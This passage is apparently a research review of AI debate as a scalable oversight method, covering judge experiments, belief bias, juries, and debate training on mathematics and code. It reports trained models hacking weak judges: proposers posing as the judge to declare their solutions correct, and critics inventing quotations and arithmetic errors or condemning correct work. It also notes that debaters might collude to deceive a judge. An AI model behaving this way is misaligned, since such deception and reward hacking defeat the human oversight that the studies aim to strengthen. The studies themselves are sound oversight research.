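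Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They then rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, using debates modelled on those of Kenton and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but debater ratings stayed flat. PrOntoQA and QuALITY gave similar results, while on BoolQ neither rating changed much. Engels and colleagues expected debater ratings to stay flat in an adversarial game, presumably because greater skill benefits both sides. They considered this promising because a specialised judge might then stay reliable even with very persuasive debaters.

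The main calculation concerns a chain of oversight in which a trusted model judges a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted judge of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for its steps. Adding steps narrows the gap between each judge and the model it judges, but it also adds chances to fail. For debate, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% with a total gap of 400 rating points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The chance is lower for stronger systems.

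That figure is low. The judge in these debates chooses between two sides, so a judge who tossed a coin would win half of single-step games. The estimate is also rough, because Chatbot Arena measures people's preferences as well as models' abilities, and the method assumes that performance rises in a straight line between two plateaus. Engels and colleagues also assumed the debaters really oppose each other. They warned that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would make the estimate too high.

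### Settling the disagreement before the judge decides

All these experiments used free-form debate, in which no rule narrows the dispute to a single claim. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also studies this kind of debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) brought back narrowing but replaced the contest between debaters with collaboration.

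In this protocol, two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then decides whether to keep its own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a verdict. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

Jiang and colleagues took expert-level multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks and kept 620 cases in which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The two models were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows average accuracy.

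| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent cases | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always the better model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of twelve combinations of models, judge and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. The advantage was limited to weak judges. Jiang and colleagues compared three judges of different ability, using the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge and did worse than debate by about three points with the other two.

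Debate did very badly here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who picked between them at random would score 50%. Just learning which two answers were in dispute would therefore be enough to explain the improvement from 19.6% to 49.2%, without any help from the arguments. Judges did better when they read two independent cases than when they read a debate, so the exchange itself seems to have confused them.

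The judge contributes little to the success of disagreement resolution either. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time, so its accuracy was essentially that of the answers they agreed on. On average, always taking the first answer of the better model in each pair would have been slightly more accurate, but a user would have to know which model was better.

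So the protocol helps a weak judge mainly by leaving it little to decide. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models follow instructions and reason honestly, and stated that dishonest models would defeat both protocols to a similar extent. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, the contest is supposed to produce honesty. A judge that accepts whatever the two models agree on would almost never reject a false answer they agreed on.

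## Judges who already hold a belief

The judge in Theorem 1 has limited computing power but never makes a mistake. People make mistakes, and some are worse for debate than others. If a judge occasionally misreads a sentence, the errors are random, and asking several judges will remove most of them. But a judge who believes that no aircraft has ever flown faster than sound will get a group of questions wrong in the same direction, and so will anyone else who shares the belief.

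### How a false belief could decide a debate

The first worry Irving and colleagues list about debate is belief bias. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. His refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Since a debate follows only one path through the possible arguments, the debaters may never defend that premise.

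They suggested several remedies, including a majority vote among judges, more weight for the better judges, different instructions, and training. They cited research in which tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was prone to belief bias. They also expected optimal debaters to try to reduce or amplify the judge's bias, which would help the honest side only if reducing it is easier.

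*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why even rare human errors could matter a great deal. Suppose judges answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. A dishonest debater trained to win could steer every debate towards the remaining 1%, and the judges would then be wrong most of the time.

The post proposes letting Bob overrule the judge's answers on a small fraction, ε, of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that still holds with that many errors, wherever they fall. A commenter objected that Bob could use all his overrides on the few questions that decide the case at hand. Another asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. Two suggestions in reply were to have teams of experts check some of the answers, and to raise ε until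 debate stops being useful, then lower it a little. Neither method shows that the chosen ε is large enough to cover people's actual errors.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that varied juries might reduce the danger of such errors, although a majority vote preserves any error that most jurors share. A dishonest debater is unlikely to lack persuasive skill, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

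### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They assessed claims from a set of 121 that other researchers had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, spent three rounds reading and questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The models had reference sources to cite, so the debaters also had more information than the judge.

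| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a difference unlikely to be due to chance given 448 sessions of each. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges benefited most, because debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among them and 4.7 among sceptics. But those advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, and even that contrast may be due to chance (p = 0.13).

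The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general view of the pandemic poorly predicted whether they would get a particular claim wrong. People's confidence in their first answer is better evidence about belief bias. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with confidence below 40, 50.0% of those between 40 and 70, and 33.3% of those above 70. Belief bias would produce this pattern, although claims that people confidently get wrong may also be harder to argue about.

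In consultancy, by contrast, judges who disagreed with the consultant at the start switched to the consultant's answer in about 60% of sessions. Half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it. Rahman and colleagues say that disagreement often triggers resistance, but these figures look more like deference.

Across all consultancies, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. At those rates, consultancy would have matched debate's accuracy if consultants had chosen their own side and chosen the right one 70% of the time. As in earlier studies, debate's lead over consultancy depends on consultants having to defend a wrong answer half the time.

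Judges were overconfident in both formats. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. Debate judges scored 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%, and consultancy judges scored 0.335.

### Ten unfamiliar topics

In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose questions where a general belief would bear directly on the answer. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that many people have not followed, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. For example, the United States limited an existing market in the 1970s by banning supersonic passenger flights, but a person who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never worked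 will probably think that American policy at the time was about exploratory research.

The experiment used 507 people's responses across five conditions, and each person took part in only one session.

1. The participant says which of two general statements about the topic is true.
2. The participant chooses between two specific statements and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The participant reads a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, or questions a single consultant.
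4. The participant chooses again and gives a new confidence rating.

The table shows accuracy on the specific question for the two main conditions.

| Format | General belief | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
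| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 in debate.

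The final figure of 57.6% is less impressive than the rise, because someone tossing a coin would get at least 53 of the 92 questions right about 9% of the time. The debate group had also started ten points below the consultancy group, and the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

In the study's other two conditions, people read the same kind of debate and answered alone before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither rise was significant by itself. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of those who changed their answer, 58 moved towards the truth and 25 away from it, a split that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The combined results are therefore stronger evidence that debate helped these judges, but the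 gain was probably closer to ten percentage points than sixteen.

People with a false general belief gained the most from debate in the 92-person group, mainly because they had more wrong answers to correct. Of the 36 people with a false belief who started with the wrong answer, 13 (36%) switched to the right one after reading the debate, compared with 6 of 18 (33%) among people with a true belief. About two thirds of each group kept their wrong answer. In these small groups, a false belief about the topic did not make people harder to correct.

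Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. It may, but their evidence is very weak. In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. This was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). The researchers point out that it is almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the question under debate. But the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the comparison doesn't show that the two are equal.

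### A liar with a prescribed line

Carro and colleagues required the debater defending the false statement to stay consistent with the false general belief, and the debater defending the true statement to stay consistent with the true belief. They added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

The rule probably made lying harder. In a published debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Its opponent has to maintain that nobody had built an aircraft that could fly reliably at such speeds for commercial use. A liar free to choose its position could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the American government did about it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that debates over fixed statements test how judges do on average, while Voudouris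 and colleagues think the worst case a debater could reach matters more.

Other features of the design made the honest side's task harder. Nothing marked a quotation or a fact as verified, and participants had agreed not to look anything up, so a dishonest debater could invent evidence. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts in each field check them. The study is fairly good evidence that people can learn from a debate on a subject they know little about, even if they start with a mistaken view. It is weaker evidence about debates in which a debater has been trained to exploit the mistakes people make most consistently.

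### Juries

The case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, whose theorem of 1785 is the first of those described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

If three judges vote independently, the majority is right 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Adding more judges raises the first figure and lowers the second.

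After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure in the human experiments. Both rises were significant (p = .028), but after the debates weighted voting was right in only two more groups than majority voting, so there is no real evidence that weighting helped. The UK AI Security Institute still lists how to weight judges' responses as an open problem.

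The results also matched Condorcet's warning. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time when most members of a group held the true general belief, and 41.7% of the time when most held the false one. Individuals with a false belief were right 44.4% of the time after a debate, and from that rate the formula predicts almost exactly the 41.7% figure. A vote therefore helps against random errors and against a false belief that only a minority holds, but it slightly reduces accuracy when most of the jury is more likely to be wrong than right.

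Group discussion did not improve accuracy either. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Juries of language models did no better. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs and had them deliberate in panels of three. When the panel had to reach a consensus, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed sides 54% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. However, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, though the researchers could not tell whether the variety of models or of personas was responsible.

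*SLMJury* (2026), a separate test of models judging whether answers were correct, reports that the best three-model jury scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. The strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

### Beliefs about the AI system

A judge may also have a belief about the system making the argument. People who know that a model is usually right have a reason to accept its answer before reading the case for it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it.

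Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, looked for such effects in data from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, people who could chat with a language model answered questions better than people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, the conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, and people did best when they didn't chat at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

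This strategy can produce good scores without real oversight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 55% alone. Suppose also that the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person accepts the model's answers only on the other 60% of questions, the pair scores 82%. That is higher than either scores alone, although the person has never noticed an error in the model's reasoning. Once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer, the pair does no better than the model alone.

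In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and a GPT-3.5 chatbot that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who used the chatbot were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. Neither group did better than if they had accepted all the chatbot's answers.

Their main experiment gave participants much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and could research it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but these questions made no overall difference. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong.

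Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns and say that their results reveal little about such methods, but the bias they describe is relevant to how experimenters run debates. When two copies of a model defend assigned answers, the judge can't tell which answer the model would have given, and so can't defer to it. In open debate and in the proposer–critic format, the judge may well know, and people who trust the model may then favor its answer from the start. Experiments with assigned sides would not detect this bias.

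### Models in place of human judges

Most recent experiments use language models as judges because they are cheap and fast. Kenton and colleagues described their model judges as stand-ins for people. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to human and model judges, which allows a more direct check of whether models can fill that role. The table shows results for models that were not told what to believe.

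| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The researchers conclude that debate helps people correct their judgements but does not reliably help weaker models. This comparison is less direct than it sounds, because the people started near 50% and most of the models near 85% or higher. These models had probably seen the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate, and it could still make them doubt a right answer. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Results also varied widely between models, which is a problem for anyone using one as a stand-in. An experimenter who picked GPT-5.2 would have reached the opposite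 conclusion from one who picked Gemma.

The researchers told the models in the system prompt which general belief to hold. With a false belief assigned, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 13.1% before the debate and to 8.1% after the model read the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Accuracy among people with a false belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The prompt told models to answer authentically from the assigned viewpoint but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its answer may be giving more weight to the first instruction, and this seems hard to distinguish from belief bias.

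Rahman and colleagues tried to make their model judges more human by giving GPT-4o detailed personas based on their participants' age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. GPT-4o then judged the same claims as the participants. With a persona, it was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right after 70.1% of debates, and GPT-4o without a persona after 69.8%.

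Rahman and colleagues took this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced AI. But the result also shows that the model imitated people poorly, because a faithful copy of a person who is right 70% of the time should also be right about 70% of the time. The model with a persona gave the same verdict as the human judge in 66.1% of debates. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Without a persona, the model was less accurate, so the same calculation gives only 58%, yet it agreed with the human judge slightly more often, in 67.9% of debates. In debates, the personas therefore made the model more accurate without making its verdicts more like those of the human judges.

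Model judges are still useful for some purposes. When the debaters had a story that the judge couldn't see, Khan and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy for both human and model judges, probably because neither kind of judge could know the answer beforehand. Results that depend on what the judge already believes are much less likely to carry over from model judges to people.

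Fine-tuning a model on real people's verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, seems better than describing a person in a prompt as a way to build a stand-in for a human judge. Irving and colleagues, whose 2018 proposal needs such a stand-in anyway, suggested checking it by showing the same debates to the model and to people. That check would have to include topics on which many people are confidently wrong, and compare individual verdicts as well as overall accuracy. If the model is more accurate than the people it replaces, debate could look safe even though a dishonest debater could exploit errors that those people make and the model doesn't.

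## Training models by debate on problems with checkable answers

In most experiments so far, the debaters were ordinary language models prompted to debate. They had not been rewarded for persuading a particular judge, so they had no practice at exploiting that judge's weaknesses. Training gives them that practice over thousands of debates. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters this way, so a training run is the most direct test of their idea.

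In 2026, three teams trained models by debate, or imitated such training, on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, all with answers that a program can check. In the debate runs, the teams used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy, not to set rewards.

### Why proposer accuracy now matters most

In earlier training runs on QuALITY, such as those by Arnesen and colleagues, the experimenters assigned each debater an answer, so training could not make the answers more accurate. In the 2026 experiments, a proposer writes its own solution and a critic comments on it. Google DeepMind's researchers explain in their blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that they would keep only the proposer's first response once the model is in use. The critic and the later speeches make the reward more accurate during training. Proposer accuracy is therefore the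 result that counts, and judge accuracy matters only as far as it affects proposer accuracy.

A judge can be wrong more often than right and still train a model towards right solutions. In an invented example, a judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 70% of the solutions are right, the judge's verdicts are correct only 42.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a right solution is four times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one, so training would still favour right solutions. The research group Arcadia Alignment points out that the judge only has to be informative on average.

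### Imitating training with best-of-N

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and a run may fail only because someone chose the wrong settings. In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment published a test that uses less compute by replacing training with best-of-N sampling for both the proposer and the critic.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. It writes 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique.
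3. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, reads each combination and says in one word whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no".
4. A formula gives the probability that a proposer or critic of a chosen strength would pick each text.

The formula describes someone who draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, putting each one back before the next draw, and keeps the one with the highest score. If r is a solution's rank, with 1 for the lowest score and N for the highest, the chance of ending up with that solution is

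(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw beats this solution. The second is the chance that every draw is worse than it, which means the solution was never drawn. Raising n corresponds to a proposer that is better at pleasing the judge, and it requires no new sampling.

The table applies the formula to a pool of four solutions with invented scores, for n = 2.

| Solution | Correct? | Score without a critique | Chance of being picked | Score after a critique | Chance of being picked |
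|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.9 | 7/16 | 0.3 | 3/16 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 | 5/16 | 0.7 | 7/16 |
| C | Yes | 0.6 | 3/16 | 0.5 | 5/16 |
| D | No | 0.4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 1/16 |

A random pick is correct half the time. Without critiques, best-of-2 is also correct half the time. Best-of-10 is correct only 5.6% of the time, because it nearly always picks the persuasive wrong answer A. With critiques, best-of-2 is correct 75% of the time and best-of-10 is correct 99.9% of the time.

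Arcadia Alignment strengthens the critic in the same way, but reverses the ranking so that the critiques most damaging to the solution become the most likely. It then scores each solution by its average over the critiques this stronger critic would choose. The selection is nested because the proposer takes the critic's best replies into account when picking its solution.

The full procedure takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model and costs around $500 per problem, which partly explains why the main test covered only 28 problems. The problems came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an easier predecessor of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs written for the proof checker Lean). Sonnet had solved each problem in some of its attempts, but in no more than 60% of them.

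Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic generally improved the proposer's accuracy, and it counteracted judge hacking on the programming problems and Lean proofs. Replacing the critic with extra thinking by the proposer, as long as a whole debate, worked less well than debate on the programming problems and puzzles but better on the Lean proofs.

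### The null result on a stronger critic

Making the critic stronger barely improved the proposer's accuracy, which was about the same with an ordinary critique as with the best of ten. The core of the 2018 proposal, however, is a contest between two optimising players.

The effect varied by problem. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, mainly because it was more likely to find an input on which the program fails. It did harm on at least one other, because even the best critiques contained no working counterexample and the judge had only rhetoric to go on.

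One of the published successes is less clear than it looks. The problem asks for the average number of moves a token makes as it wanders at random around a tree until it has visited every point. The proposer had guessed a formula that fits the sample case. A weak critique tested the formula on a tree with two branches of length one and calculated the average as 6, which matched the formula. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the same tree but calculated the average as 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

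The correct average is 5. One move takes the token to the end of a branch, and reaching the other end takes four more on average. So the formula is wrong, but the winning critique's arithmetic was wrong too. The judge seems to have accepted the calculation without checking it, since a check would have revealed the mistake.

Sampling noise may also hide a small benefit, because the estimates depend more on a few extreme critiques as the method selects more strongly. Arcadia Alignment describes its results on this point as inconclusive. A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post suggests another explanation. Averaging the judge's scores over the extra critiques had a large effect, while using them to find the harshest critique had very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Similarly, in the image games, averaging over many random views of a picture did about as well as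 debate.

Arcadia Alignment regards success in this kind of test as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. It is doubtful that success is necessary, because training can produce skills too rare to appear in 50 samples. But it does seem insufficient, because best-of-N handles each problem separately. It cannot discover a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next, and a trick that works on every problem is the most dangerous kind of judge hacking.

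### A critic that learned to exaggerate

Earlier in 2026, a small team trained debaters with reinforcement learning on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter version of the debate, the proposer gives a solution and the critic replies. In the longer version, the proposer then answers the critic, and the critic replies once more.

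The team compared debate with two other ways of training the proposer. In consultancy, the judge rewards the proposer without input from a critic. Training on true answers rewards every solution that matches the answer key. With the Llama judge, proposer accuracy on new problems rose in all the runs. Both versions of debate did better than consultancy and worse than training on true answers, as the team had predicted. When a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart, because that judge could recognise right solutions almost perfectly from the start.

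This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the curves come from a single random seed and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts.

Meanwhile, the Llama judge began to reject many correct solutions after about 50 of the 100 training steps in the longer debate, and its accuracy dropped sharply. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, calling correct ones incomplete or insufficient as proofs even when it had found no error. In the longer debate, it also learned to agree with the solution in its opening speech and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. These tactics also swayed the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

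The team traced this to two features of the rules. The critic earns a reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, so it gains nothing by admitting a solution is right. The critic also always speaks last. The team suggested penalising critics for objections that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They were unsure whether these changes would make the game robust or just lead to another exploit.

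Proposer accuracy nevertheless kept rising. The judge was evidently still more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one, even though it rejected far too many solutions overall. If the team had reported only judge accuracy, the run would have looked like a failure.

### Training Gemini against a weaker judge

The largest test so far comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, which shares several authors with the company's 2024 study of nine tasks. The paper compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the reward comes from a model's verdicts instead of human ones.

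The model being trained was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze so that it could not adapt to the debaters. The problems resembled those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

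1. The proposer thinks in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, also thinks in private and then writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remainder. If six votes accept the solution, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

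The judge's eight votes give a finer signal than a single vote would, because a solution that convinces the judge six times gets a higher reward than one that convinces it five times. About half of each training batch trained the model to propose solutions, and the rest trained it to critique them.

The next table shows the highest accuracy that each method reached on the held-out problems.

| Training | What determines the reward | Peak proposer accuracy |
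|---|---|---|
| No critic (RLAIF) | The judge's votes on the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | The judge's votes on the solution and critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | A comparison with the answer key | 77.3% |

The researchers describe debate's advantage as a share of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

That share sounds larger than the two-point difference it is based on, and small changes in the scores affect it a lot. If the peak without a critic had been one point higher, debate would have recovered only 30% of the gap. The figure for true answers comes from a single run, while the figure without a critic combines three runs and the figure for debate combines four. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they counted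 several attempts at the same problem as independent.

All three peaks are well above the judge's own 66.7%, so a weak judge can train a model to outperform it even without an opponent. Adding a critic raises the peak by a fairly small amount.

### What happens after the peak

The difference grew as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and stayed there for many steps. The DeepMind researchers consider this stability more important than the two extra points, and they are probably right, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

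To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP count the right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and right solutions it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 60 of these and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.52. If the proposer learns to be more convincing, so that the judge accepts 68 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93 and the MCC falls to 0.25.

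In the runs without a critic, the MCC declined steadily as the proposer learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic and declared the solution correct. It did this in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of the training and in nearly all of them after 60%. It also declared problems flawed and used an authoritative tone. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

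With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer did not start posing as the judge. The proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes said a problem was flawed.

The researchers also tried two ways to protect the judge without an opponent. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, but the proposer hacked this judge even faster than the ordinary one. In the other, the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, which lowered the peak and made the decline steeper.

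Another alternative is to make the judge commit to its own answer before considering the model's. In a separate experiment on school mathematics, a Qwen3 model learned to raise a judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94% while the model's true accuracy stayed at 20%. With this defence, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 72% to 1%. The defence can't replace debate on problems the judge can't solve, which is where debate would matter most. But the Gemini judge could solve two thirds of its problems, so comparing debate with this defence would help show how much of debate's benefit requires an opponent.

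Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that training might cycle, with honesty and lying taking turns to win. To check for this, the DeepMind researchers matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in the run. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently and there was no clear cycle. This is some evidence that the two had settled into a stable pattern, though not necessarily the best that either side could do.

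### A weaker judge and dishonest instructions

To test a wider gap in ability, the DeepMind researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, hacking set in faster than it had with the ordinary judge. With a critique alone, the weakened judge's reliability held up much less well than the ordinary judge's. Judge reliability and proposer accuracy were still higher with a critique than without a critic, and higher again with both a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge started out less reliable than the ordinary judge with a critique alone, but its reliability declined at about the same rate and proposer accuracy was nearly the same.

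The transcripts are less reassuring, because the critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capitals. The proposer's rebuttals used the same style. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to compare.

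In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. It complied at first, and sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. Training then overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy ended up close to that of the ordinary runs. This also happened without a critic, so the result mostly shows that rewards affect the proposer's behavior more strongly than prompts do. As before, debate kept the judge reliable for longer.

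When the critic was told to mislead the weakened judge, however, it invented arithmetic errors, and the judge accepted them. Training did not correct this, because the critic is rewarded for misleading the judge about a right solution. The proposer still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

Neither test gives much evidence about a model that has dishonest aims of its own. Training can easily remove the effect of a prompt, and the researchers call this a relatively mild stress test. They did not test models that have learned to be misaligned, leaving that for later work.

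### Word limits

All the successful debate runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 visible words and penalised it for exceeding the limit. Without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards longer texts, and the critic had learned to exploit this. The researchers conclude that with current models and rules, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" of debate training unless something restrains the players.

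Results were similar for all three word limits, so the exact limit does not seem to matter much within that range. At 150 words, though, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game.

One version of the prompt told the critic to be an "honest broker" who confirms right solutions, and another told it to make the strongest possible case against every solution. Under both prompts, the critic often conceded early in training but hardly ever did by the end.

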